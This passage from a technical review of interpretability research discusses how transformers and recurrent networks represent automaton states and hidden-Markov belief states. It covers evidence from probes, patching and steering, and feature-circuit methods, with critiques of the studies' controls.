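Both types of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then got much worse. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. The parity-associative models still predicted parity correctly at lengths where they got the full state wrong. They had also learned to predict parity over the whole sequence before they could predict the state.

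GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Model size made little difference. An intermediate training task could determine which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the associative one. Untrained models that first learned to predict artificial documents, in which certain actions tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random documents did not affect which algorithm models learned, so extra training alone was not the cause.

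### What a prediction adds

Activation heatmaps are complicated enough that a researcher can usually find some explanation for them afterwards. The heatmap doesn't test such an explanation, because the researcher chose it to fit. But the sequential, parallel and associative algorithms all came from earlier work. Each implies a specific pattern that is incompatible with the others, and the models could have matched none of these patterns.

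The parity-associative algorithm is less clearly a prediction, because Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for it and may have formulated it after seeing some of the results. Most of the evidence for it comes from its other implications, which could have turned out to be false. These include the wrong-parity answers after patching and the attention heads that follow odd actions.

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. Prefix patching shows where the first action has an influence, but not what the activations contain. A model that gathered lists of raw actions over doubling spans and combined them only at the end would produce the same patching pattern. The probe results are evidence against this, because probes can read the states of longer and longer sequences from layer to layer. An interchange intervention, like the swap at position 4 in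 the shell game, would be a more direct test.

The parity-associative algorithm is also only partly specified, because its description omits how the network combines the information that parity leaves out. Different training runs encoded that information differently.

### Models that learn only part of the state

Parity is one example of a broader kind of partial solution. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 100 actions from many sets of rearrangements. Their standard model had four layers, enough for the doubling construction to cover only 16 of them. After the first few positions, the models narrowed the answer to a class of possible states and guessed almost evenly among them.

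The even rearrangements of four objects, for example, have 12 states in three classes of four. One model picked the right class 99.96 per cent of the time but the right state only 24.98 per cent of the time, almost exactly one in four. The full set of rearrangements of four objects has two classes, even and odd, with 12 states each. When models picked the right class in that task, they picked the right state about one time in 12. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar result for five objects, where small transformers that learned parity scored about 1 in 60 and the others about 1 in 120.

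These classes contain exactly the information that does not depend on the order of the actions. Zhang and Li prove that, on long random sequences, a predictor that ignores order has an accuracy of at most one divided by the class size. When they shuffled the earlier actions, the models' predictions hardly changed. A model that ignores order can score 25 per cent on 12 states, which could be mistaken for the score of an automaton that sometimes makes errors. The even rearrangements of five objects have no such classes, and transformers trained on them stayed at chance.

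Recurrent networks also learned partial states, including some that depend on order. In one network trained on the even rearrangements of five objects, a three-dimensional part of the hidden state encoded 20 classes of three states each, arranged roughly like the corners of a dodecahedron. Zhang and Li swapped this part between two runs, then gave both runs the same remaining actions. Each run's later predictions followed the class from the other run. This interchange intervention on part of an automaton's state shows that the network carries the class forward and uses it.

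### Models that write each state down

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that write out every state as a token, as one of Liu and colleagues' models did. The model reads all the actions, then writes the states in order.

They tested three sets of actions with 60 states each: addition on a 60-hour clock, the even rearrangements of four objects combined with addition on a five-hour clock, and the even rearrangements of five objects. Only the first two are solvable. The model learned all three almost perfectly. It also succeeded when training sequences used only one kind of action and test sequences mixed several kinds, which is evidence against the model using a shortcut based only on the list of actions.

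To find which components affect the answer, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP or attention head at a time with its output on a prompt that led to a different state. The first MLP affected the answer at the position of the next action, and the late MLPs affected it at the last position. Individual attention heads had little effect, even though only attention can bring information about the next action to the last position. Several heads may carry this information, which would explain why replacing one makes little difference.

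Their other main results are correlational. They used the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token, to measure how much each late MLP raised the score of the correct state. Layer 11, the last layer, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. Only the final output step follows this layer, so the estimate should be close to its actual effect. For earlier layers, the logit lens misses any influence they have through later layers.

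They then assigned individual neurons to states. With 60 actions and 60 previous states, there are 3,600 pairs, and exactly 60 lead to any given next state. For each neuron, they took the 60 pairs on which it contributed most and counted how many led to the same state. They assigned the neuron to that state if the count was at least 12, whereas 60 pairs chosen at random would contain one match on average. This assigned 90.0 per cent of neurons in layer 11, 79.6 per cent in layer 10 and 38.7 per cent in layer 9. For about 15.5 per cent of the neurons in layer 11, all 60 pairs led to the same state.

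That baseline is too low. A neuron's contribution on a pair is its activity multiplied by how strongly its output favours the state that the pair leads to. A neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 pairs would therefore get a perfect score, because its top 60 would be the pairs leading to the state its output favours most. The percentages combine what neurons respond to with what they write, and the transition table is used both to rank the pairs and to score the ranking. Running the same test on an untrained model would show how many neurons pass the threshold without any learning.

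A more direct test is to change the written states. When Zhang and colleagues made earlier states in the list false but left the latest one correct, the model's next state was still almost always right. When the latest state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017. The answer therefore depends causally on the latest written state and hardly at all on earlier ones, as the automaton's rule requires.

The fall in accuracy does not establish that the model applied the rule to the false state, because an accuracy of 0.017 is about 1 in 60, the rate for random guessing. To tell whether the model applied the rule or guessed, one would have to count how often it wrote the state that follows from the false one.

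The model's method also depended on its training. After training on lists with errors, it gave the correct next state 89.6 per cent of the time when the latest state was false. Masking experiments suggest that it attended to an earlier position, where it had already computed the correct state internally. A model trained on lists with some states left out could compute up to three steps ahead. Suppressing the skipped state left a probe almost unable to read the one after it, which suggests that the model computed these steps in successive layers. Step-by-step simulation inside a transformer is therefore possible over short spans, though Li and colleagues did not find it.

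Even with the states written down, accuracy fell on sequences longer than those in training. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 actions got 99 per cent of sequences right at length 20, 52.7 per cent at 23 and none at 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths.

### Testing whether two histories lead to the same state

To support their claim that the model contains an automaton, Zhang and colleagues used two measures, compression and distinction. They adapted both from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether models that predict sequences well have learned a consistent automaton.

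The measures come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata. In the smallest automaton for a language, two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are valid after both.

Checking only the next token can miss large differences between states. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. A move is valid if its column still has room. Suppose the first column has room for three more discs on one board and five on another, and the other columns are the same. The same next moves are valid on both boards, and the shortest sequence of moves that is valid on only one of them is four discs in the first column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has learned nothing about the board, but with columns 1,000 discs high, it predicts a valid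 next move in more than 99 per cent of states.

Compression tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction tests pairs of histories that lead to different states. Distinction recall is the share of the shortest distinguishing continuations that the model correctly accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Distinction precision is the share of the differences found in the model that are real. The model that gives every column the same probability has a distinction recall of zero.

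Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. The automaton has about 21 million states, each consisting of the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to the length of each street, and a third on random walks.

| Training data | Valid next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
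|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place, and it missed most of the continuations that should have distinguished different places. Yet it found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time, and all three models met the usual standards for having learned the map.

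Compression is a strict measure because a pair fails if the model is inconsistent even once across 30 sampled continuations. If each continuation had 40 turns, there would be 1,200 chances to fail. A model that was consistent on 99.94 per cent of them would still fail about half of the pairs if the errors were independent. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 could therefore reflect rare errors, and the model scored 1.00 when the test covered only one turn ahead.

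Other results suggest that the problem is more than occasional mistakes. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets with impossible directions and connections that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

They also forced the models to take detours, in one version by replacing some turns with the valid turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time with 75 per cent of its turns replaced.

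Two models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00. Both had scored about equally on earlier tests based on next moves and probes. A trained transformer can therefore come very close to the right automaton, and varied training data seems to help. The language models of the time did poorly on the same measures. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

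Zhang and colleagues kept the names but measured something different. They compared the sets of active neurons in late MLPs, N₁ and N₂, on two prompts:

compression = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|.

For prompts that lead to different states, distinction is 1 minus the same fraction. Both measures averaged close to 1 at every step for all three sets of actions. This result is correlational, and it is less impressive because the next state is also the next token, so neurons that promote that token should be active whenever the model is about to write it. Overlap between neurons at a single step also cannot show whether two histories remain equivalent over many later steps, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

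The neurons also encode more information than the state. On average, 79.7 per cent of the active neurons in layer 11 belonged to the correct state, but only 25.3 per cent of the neurons assigned to that state were active. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that different steps activate different neurons for the same state. An automaton's state does not include the step number, so the automaton is at best a simplified description of what this layer computes.

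### Pretrained models on ordinary language

Li and colleagues left open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied pretrained models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, using short stories about objects in seven boxes. Each story describes where each object starts and how some objects are put into boxes, removed or moved. It ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

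If the model kept an up-to-date record of every box, a probe at the last word should be able to read each object's location. For objects mentioned in the story, such probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time. That box's earlier contents did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, though they should have if the model used a sequential algorithm. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question. Their interventions are stronger evidence than the failed linear probes, which cannot rule out a record in some other form.

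Those interventions also tested how the model handles removal. Probes could detect that an object had been removed both at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing this information at the object's name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore uses a removal mark that applies to the object itself, regardless of which box it was in.

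This mechanism would work on the original stories, in which each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail and wrote 300 stories for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and one pill is removed | 56% | 27% |
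| An object is removed and then put into another box | 62% | 1% |

The story about the hat is ambiguous, since a human reader might also decide that the hat is gone. The example with the two pills is a clearer test. Erasing the removal mark restored the missing pill in about three quarters of the failures in both models, which links the errors to the mechanism. The larger model almost never failed when an object returned, so it must have some way of overriding the mark.

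The task may explain the contrast with permutation puzzles. Tang and colleagues suspect that models have little reason to update a state step by step when every sentence names the object it affects. A model can usually find the apple by looking up the last sentence that mentions it. In a permutation puzzle, a swap of the first two places moves whatever is there, so the model has to combine it with the earlier swaps.

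*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by this kind of difference, using programs that change variables. The easiest tasks assign a value once, and the next level lets a new value replace it. Harder tasks compute the new value from the old one, as in x = x + 5, and the hardest set one variable to the value of another or swap the two. Current Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels but much worse on the harder ones as sequences grew longer, with scores near zero on the hardest problems. These results measure only the models' answers, so they do not identify an algorithm. A pretrained model could be compared more closely with Li and colleagues' models by giving it stories in which people swap the contents of two boxes, and applying prefix patching to the sentences that describe the swaps. Those sentences would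 not name the contents.

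## Hidden Markov models: discrete states or continuous beliefs

In the permutation puzzles and the Manhattan directions, the input determines the state exactly, but in other sequences the tokens give only partial evidence about the state. Researchers usually describe such a sequence with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between a finite number of hidden states and writes a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. A researcher who designed the process can calculate the best possible predictions and check whether a transformer trained on the tokens represents the process's states.

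### Predicting two hidden coins

Suppose a dealer tosses one of two coins behind a screen and calls out the result. The red coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the blue coin 20 per cent. After each toss, the dealer switches coins with probability 0.1.

Before the first toss, each coin has a probability of 0.5. If the result is heads, the chance of red and heads together was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of blue and heads was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The coin was therefore red with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The dealer may now change coins, so the probability that the next toss uses red is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Two more tosses give:

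| Toss | Result | Probability of red before the result | After the result | For the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | heads | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | tails | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

This probability distribution over the hidden states is the belief state. It contains everything in the past results that helps to predict future ones. Recording only the most likely coin would lose some of this information. Red is more likely for both the third and fourth tosses, but the chance of heads is 0.70 on the third and only 0.53 on the fourth.

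Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**).

Here, η is the list of current probabilities and x is the new token. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, writes x and moves to state j. The vector **1** contains only ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For heads, the matrix has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

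The update has the same form as an automaton's transition rule, since the next belief depends only on the current belief and the new token. But the best predictor of this two-state process needs infinitely many states, because a run of heads takes the probability of red to 0.74, 0.84, 0.86 and so on, approaching 0.87 without reaching it.

### The geometry of beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy within the original, and repeating this produces a fractal of reachable beliefs.

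They then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief for each input. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

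Mess3 has a weakness as a test. With the two coins, the chance of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of red, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. Mess3's beliefs follow from its next-token probabilities in the same way. The last layer of a model that predicts Mess3 well must therefore contain nearly the same information as the beliefs, whether or not the model tracks hidden states.

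A second process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then their parity. Only 36 beliefs about its hidden state are possible, so a finite automaton could track them exactly. Many of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs with the distances between their representations in the network and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was 0.31. The network therefore distinguishes histories even when their differences affect only later tokens. However, the regression recovered the full geometry only from the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network has a circuit for updating beliefs.

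### How attention approximates the update

A transformer with only a few layers cannot apply this update token by token. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows what one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 do instead. Attention starts from the average belief and adds, for each token, the correction that token would justify if it were the only one observed. The corrections shrink by a constant factor with each step back in the text.

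For the two coins, this factor is 0.8. After heads, heads and tails, the sum is 0.5 + 0.154 + 0.192 − 0.240 = 0.606, but the correct probability of red is 0.547. The sum is wrong because the weight given to each toss should depend on the other tosses. In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched such sums, and the MLP then bent it into approximately the right shape.

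The theory also predicted that networks with a single attention head would fail on some processes. If the dealer usually changed coins, heads would be evidence for blue on the next toss and for red on the one after, so the corrections would alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern. Networks with one head did predict such processes poorly, and adding a second head solved the problem. On this account, these networks, like the one-layer construction for parity, compute the state at each position without using the state at the previous position.

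A network trained on several processes at once may store a separate belief about each one rather than a belief about their joint state. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes so that each token encoded one output from each. A belief about the joint state needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need ten in total. During training, the number of dimensions that explained 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell to about ten. A diagram of the joint process would therefore describe this network poorly, even though it would describe the data correctly.

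### Whether the network uses the belief

A regression shows only that the belief is present. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the activations of the 2024 Mess3 transformer. Ordinary regression recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the directions it found hardly changed the output.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For each direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

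w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. With invented numbers, a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 5 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with covariance 10⁻¹⁰ and variance 10⁻¹² gets a weight of 100, although it barely varies. If λ/n is 0.001, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to about 10⁻⁷. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

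With a suitable penalty, the probe fitted the beliefs less closely, but steering with it worked. The mean squared error between the steered output and the correct one fell from 0.214 to 0.002. A rotation learned directly from interventions, like the one Geiger and colleagues used for hierarchical equality, worked about as well and found similar directions.

These interventions took place immediately before the output, so they show that the output depends on the belief or the equivalent next-token prediction, but not that one belief produces the next. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar test on a transformer that tracks two interacting agents in separate subspaces. After the researchers replaced one agent's belief with a counterfactual one, the network predicted the counterfactual sequence almost as accurately as it ordinarily predicted the real one.

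### Beliefs in pretrained language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt, and their predictions stopped improving after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-token probabilities could explain.

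To test whether the models used the beliefs, Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from a different history. In the later layers, this moved the predictions towards those that the inserted belief implies, whereas inserting a random belief did not. In the early layers, the change often did not last, and later layers restored information about the original prediction. This would happen if later layers used information from the text again, but the experiment does not establish that they do. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the part of the belief that does not affect the next token affects later ones.

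A model could predict these processes fairly well from only a few recent tokens. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as an optimal rule that uses the last three to five tokens. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several algorithms on 75 processes and found that no algorithm matched the models in every case. They also trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a three-state process. Its attention concentrated on recent tokens, and its output weights nearly equalled those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight tokens. This may be what Piotrowski and colleagues found in another form, because a sum of separate corrections is also a linear function of recent tokens.

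Nobody knows the correct hidden process for ordinary prose. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a model's features for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, but notes that natural text has no labels to confirm that these shapes represent beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by generating readable text from a known hidden variable with eight values and training a small transformer on it.

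### When a few clusters can replace a continuum

A process with discrete states can thus produce text that a network predicts well without having any discrete states itself. This is not peculiar to transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies recurrent networks that imitate a process's jumps between states through continuous motion along orbits, sustained by noise. (A network may likewise store a count as a position on a curve and not as a set of separate values.)

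Discrete states can still be a good approximation when the tokens almost reveal the hidden state. If the two coins landed heads 99 and 1 per cent of the time, the probability that the next toss uses the red coin would lie between 0.83 and 0.90 after heads and between 0.10 and 0.17 after tails. Two states would describe these beliefs well. With the original coins, the ranges are 0.40 to 0.87 and 0.13 to 0.60, which overlap, and there is no obvious place to divide them.

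*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests how far such an approximation holds in trained transformers. It is a small preprint, first posted in May 2026, and a later revision replaced the original design and results. The test processes all have four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities, but they differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. The first state produces its most common symbol 78 per cent of the time under easy observability, 45 per cent under medium and 24 per cent under hard.

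X trained five two-layer transformers, each with a different random seed, at each level. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss (a nat is a unit of information). X then recorded their activations on new sequences and sorted the activations into four clusters using k-means, which groups nearby points. It matched each cluster to a state using the true states of some of the sequences. The method therefore relied on knowing the number of states and their names, which nobody would know for a real language model.

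With the clusters fixed, X labelled every position in sequences kept aside for evaluation, counted how often each label followed each other label, and compared the resulting table with the true transition probabilities. The transition error is

(1/4) Σ_i Σ_j T_ij ln(T_ij / T̂_ij),

where T_ij is the true probability of moving from state i to state j and T̂_ij is the recovered one. An error of zero means that the two tables are identical.

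| Transition error | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Trained network, clusters from a sparse autoencoder | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |

If shuffled labels are the only baseline, the easy case looks like a clear success. Transitions between clusters nearly matched those between hidden states. Knowing the previous cluster made the next one noticeably easier to predict, and knowing the one before that helped only a little more. Under hard observability, recovery was no better than with random labels. Recovery declined in the same way from easy to hard with a second set of transition probabilities.

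The sparse autoencoder did not help at any level. X tried only one small autoencoder with fixed settings, so this is weak evidence about whether a better one would help. Even a clean set of features would need to be compared with the untrained control, since sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable-looking features from random networks.

### What the untrained control takes away

X added the untrained control to the transition test after the main results were known. In the easy case, a network with the same architecture but random weights gave almost the same error as the trained network after the same clustering and matching. The difference of 0.0055 was too small to distinguish from chance with five seeds. Shuffling the labels destroys all order in the sequence, so it cannot separate order the network learned from order already in the text.

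Based on the published probabilities, an observer could score well without the network by using only the latest symbol to label each position. If the observer used state 1 for the first two symbols, state 2 for the third, state 3 for the fourth and state 4 for the last two, the transition error over long sequences would be about 0.10 under easy observability and 0.27 under medium. These errors are close to the untrained network's scores. The untrained network probably preserves the latest symbol well, because the symbol's embedding goes directly into the residual stream. The easy diagram may therefore be only a table of which symbols tend to follow which, and the same may be true of some of the feature assemblies in the one-layer model.

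X's other control clustered the last four symbols directly and did far worse than random labels, with an error of 1.032 in the easy case. The last symbol could still be the explanation, because this control weighted all four symbols equally. Clustering only the last symbol would have been a more useful baseline.

In the medium case, training reduced the error by 0.049 on average, and the trained network had lower error for every seed. This is the best evidence in the preprint that training organised the activations by something closer to the hidden state than the latest symbol is. However, the evidence comes from only five pairs of small networks, and the comparison was not part of the original plan.

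The control also weakens the evidence for beliefs. Linear probes recovered the correct belief from X's trained networks with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 from easy to hard, but they did about as well on the untrained ones. In the 2024 Mess3 experiment, however, the belief geometry improved during training, possibly because Mess3 stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time. Older tokens therefore matter more, and a network has more to learn about combining them.

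### Swapping and forcing states

X also intervened on the trained networks in two ways. The swap test used activation patching, replacing activations with ones from other sequences. If the four clusters matter to the output, a replacement from the same cluster should change the output less than one from a different cluster. In the forcing test, X replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of a cluster and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the corresponding state.

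| Difference in output (KL divergence) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after a swap within the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change after a swap from a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from the target state's probabilities, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance after forcing the correct cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance after forcing a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

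In the easy and medium cases, the output clearly depends on which cluster the activation belongs to, and forcing the correct cluster moves the output in the right direction. The untrained control does not undermine this result. Random weights may produce clusters that line up with the states, but nothing about random weights would make the output match those states' symbol probabilities. In the hard case, forcing any cluster brings the output closer to the target, and the choice of cluster makes almost no difference.

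Even correct forcing left a considerable distance from the target, as expected under the belief account. The target represents certainty about the current state, but when the network predicts a symbol, it has seen only the earlier ones. Even an observer who knew that the process had just been in state 1 could be only 70 per cent sure that it was still there. The centre of a cluster averages such uncertain beliefs, so it cannot represent certainty.

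The swap results fit continuous beliefs equally well, because k-means groups nearby activations, and swapping nearby activations should have little effect in any network whose output varies smoothly. A stricter test would compare replacements at the same distance from the original activation, some from inside its cluster and some from outside. If both kinds had the same effect on the output, the cluster would be only a convenient region of a continuum.

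Neither intervention tests whether one state helps to produce the next. X took the activations from a site labelled "resid_post_1", which in the usual numbering is the output of the second and last layer. Activations at that site cannot affect later positions within the network, just as the MLP features in the one-layer Anthropic model cannot affect one another. The recovered table describes how the clusters follow one another as new symbols arrive. Testing whether one state helps to produce the next would require changing an earlier layer, keeping the later symbols fixed and measuring the activations at later positions.

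## Testing connections between features in multi-layer language models

In a model with several layers, a feature in an early layer can change a feature in a later one during a single pass, while the text stays fixed. The one-layer Anthropic model cannot contain such a connection, and X's interventions at the last layer could not detect one. Researchers can calculate the strength of a connection from the weights, but the calculation treats parts of the model as constant, so they also have to check it with experiments on the model.

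### How one feature acts on another

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature as a pair of directions. The read direction determines which activations make the feature active, and the feature adds the write direction to the residual stream when active. A feature in a later layer responds if its read direction matches what an earlier feature wrote.

The influence can take several routes, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, divide into direct and indirect. On a direct route, the source's contribution either stays in the residual stream at the same position until the target reads it, or passes through attention heads, which usually carry it to a later position. On an indirect route, the source changes other features, and those change the target. For a direct edge from source s to target t, the strength is

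A_{s→t} = a_s × (**d**_sᵀ J **e**_t),

where a_s is the activity of the source, **d**_s is its write direction and **e**_t is the target's read direction. The matrix J describes what happens to the written vector on the way. The residual stream leaves it unchanged, while an attention head multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and by the share of attention that the later position gives to the earlier one.

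Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the source writes (0.5, 0, 1), and the target reads (2, 1, 0.5). The match is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so a source with activity 4 has an edge of 6 to a target at the same position. Now suppose the target is at a later position, and a head gives the source's position a quarter of its attention and turns the written vector into (1, 2, 0). The match is 4, and the edge is 4 × 0.25 × 4 = 4.

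A feature's total input is exactly the sum of the edges into it, but its activity can change much more abruptly than that input. In the Anthropic method, a feature's activity equals its input if the input exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the feature is inactive. If the threshold is 5 and other features contribute 1, the edge of 6 makes the target active at 7. Halving the source's activity reduces the edge to 3 and the total input to 4, which makes the target inactive.

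A large match does not guarantee that a connection matters. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many write and read directions match to some degree by accident, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. They found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive matches joined features that were never active together across about 150 million tokens. One correction multiplies each match by the source's average activity, weighted toward tokens on which the target is strongly active. With this correction, the strongest connections of a feature for naming games made more sense. But the correction can also give a high score to a tiny match between features that often occur together. It also handles inhibition badly, because a source that keeps its target switched off is never active alongside it.

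### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built causal graphs out of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The teacher is" and "The teachers are". The researchers measured m, the model's preference for one verb form over the other. They defined a feature's indirect effect as the change in m when activation patching replaces the feature's value with its value from the other sentence.

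Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how much m changes for a small change in a feature's activity. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has activity 0 after "teacher" and 3 after "teachers", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activity. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Because the gradient can change between the two values, they averaged it over ten points in that range. They estimated the effects of edges similarly and kept the features and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold.

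The autoencoders' reconstruction errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept each error in the graph as a node of its own, so that the graph would show how much of the behaviour their features failed to capture. To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

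where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. On sentences that they had not used to find the circuits, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. A circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each error node can carry far more information than a neuron, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

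They raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause and carry the subject's number there. This account is plausible, but it explains about a fifth of the performance.

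They also tested a classifier that had learned to use gender when identifying professions. They removed the 55 features, out of 67 in its circuit, that a person judged irrelevant. Accuracy on professions rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent on balanced data, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. This is good evidence for the labels and for the features' effects on the output. But like the faithfulness score, this experiment tests a set of features and not the connections between them.

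### Replacement models and attribution graphs

If an MLP lies between two sparse-autoencoder features, the effect of one on the other depends on how the MLP responds to everything else in the text. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Transcoder features replace the MLP's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The formula for an edge then sums the matches over every layer where the source writes before the target reads.

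Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features and chose the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The prompts were ones that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

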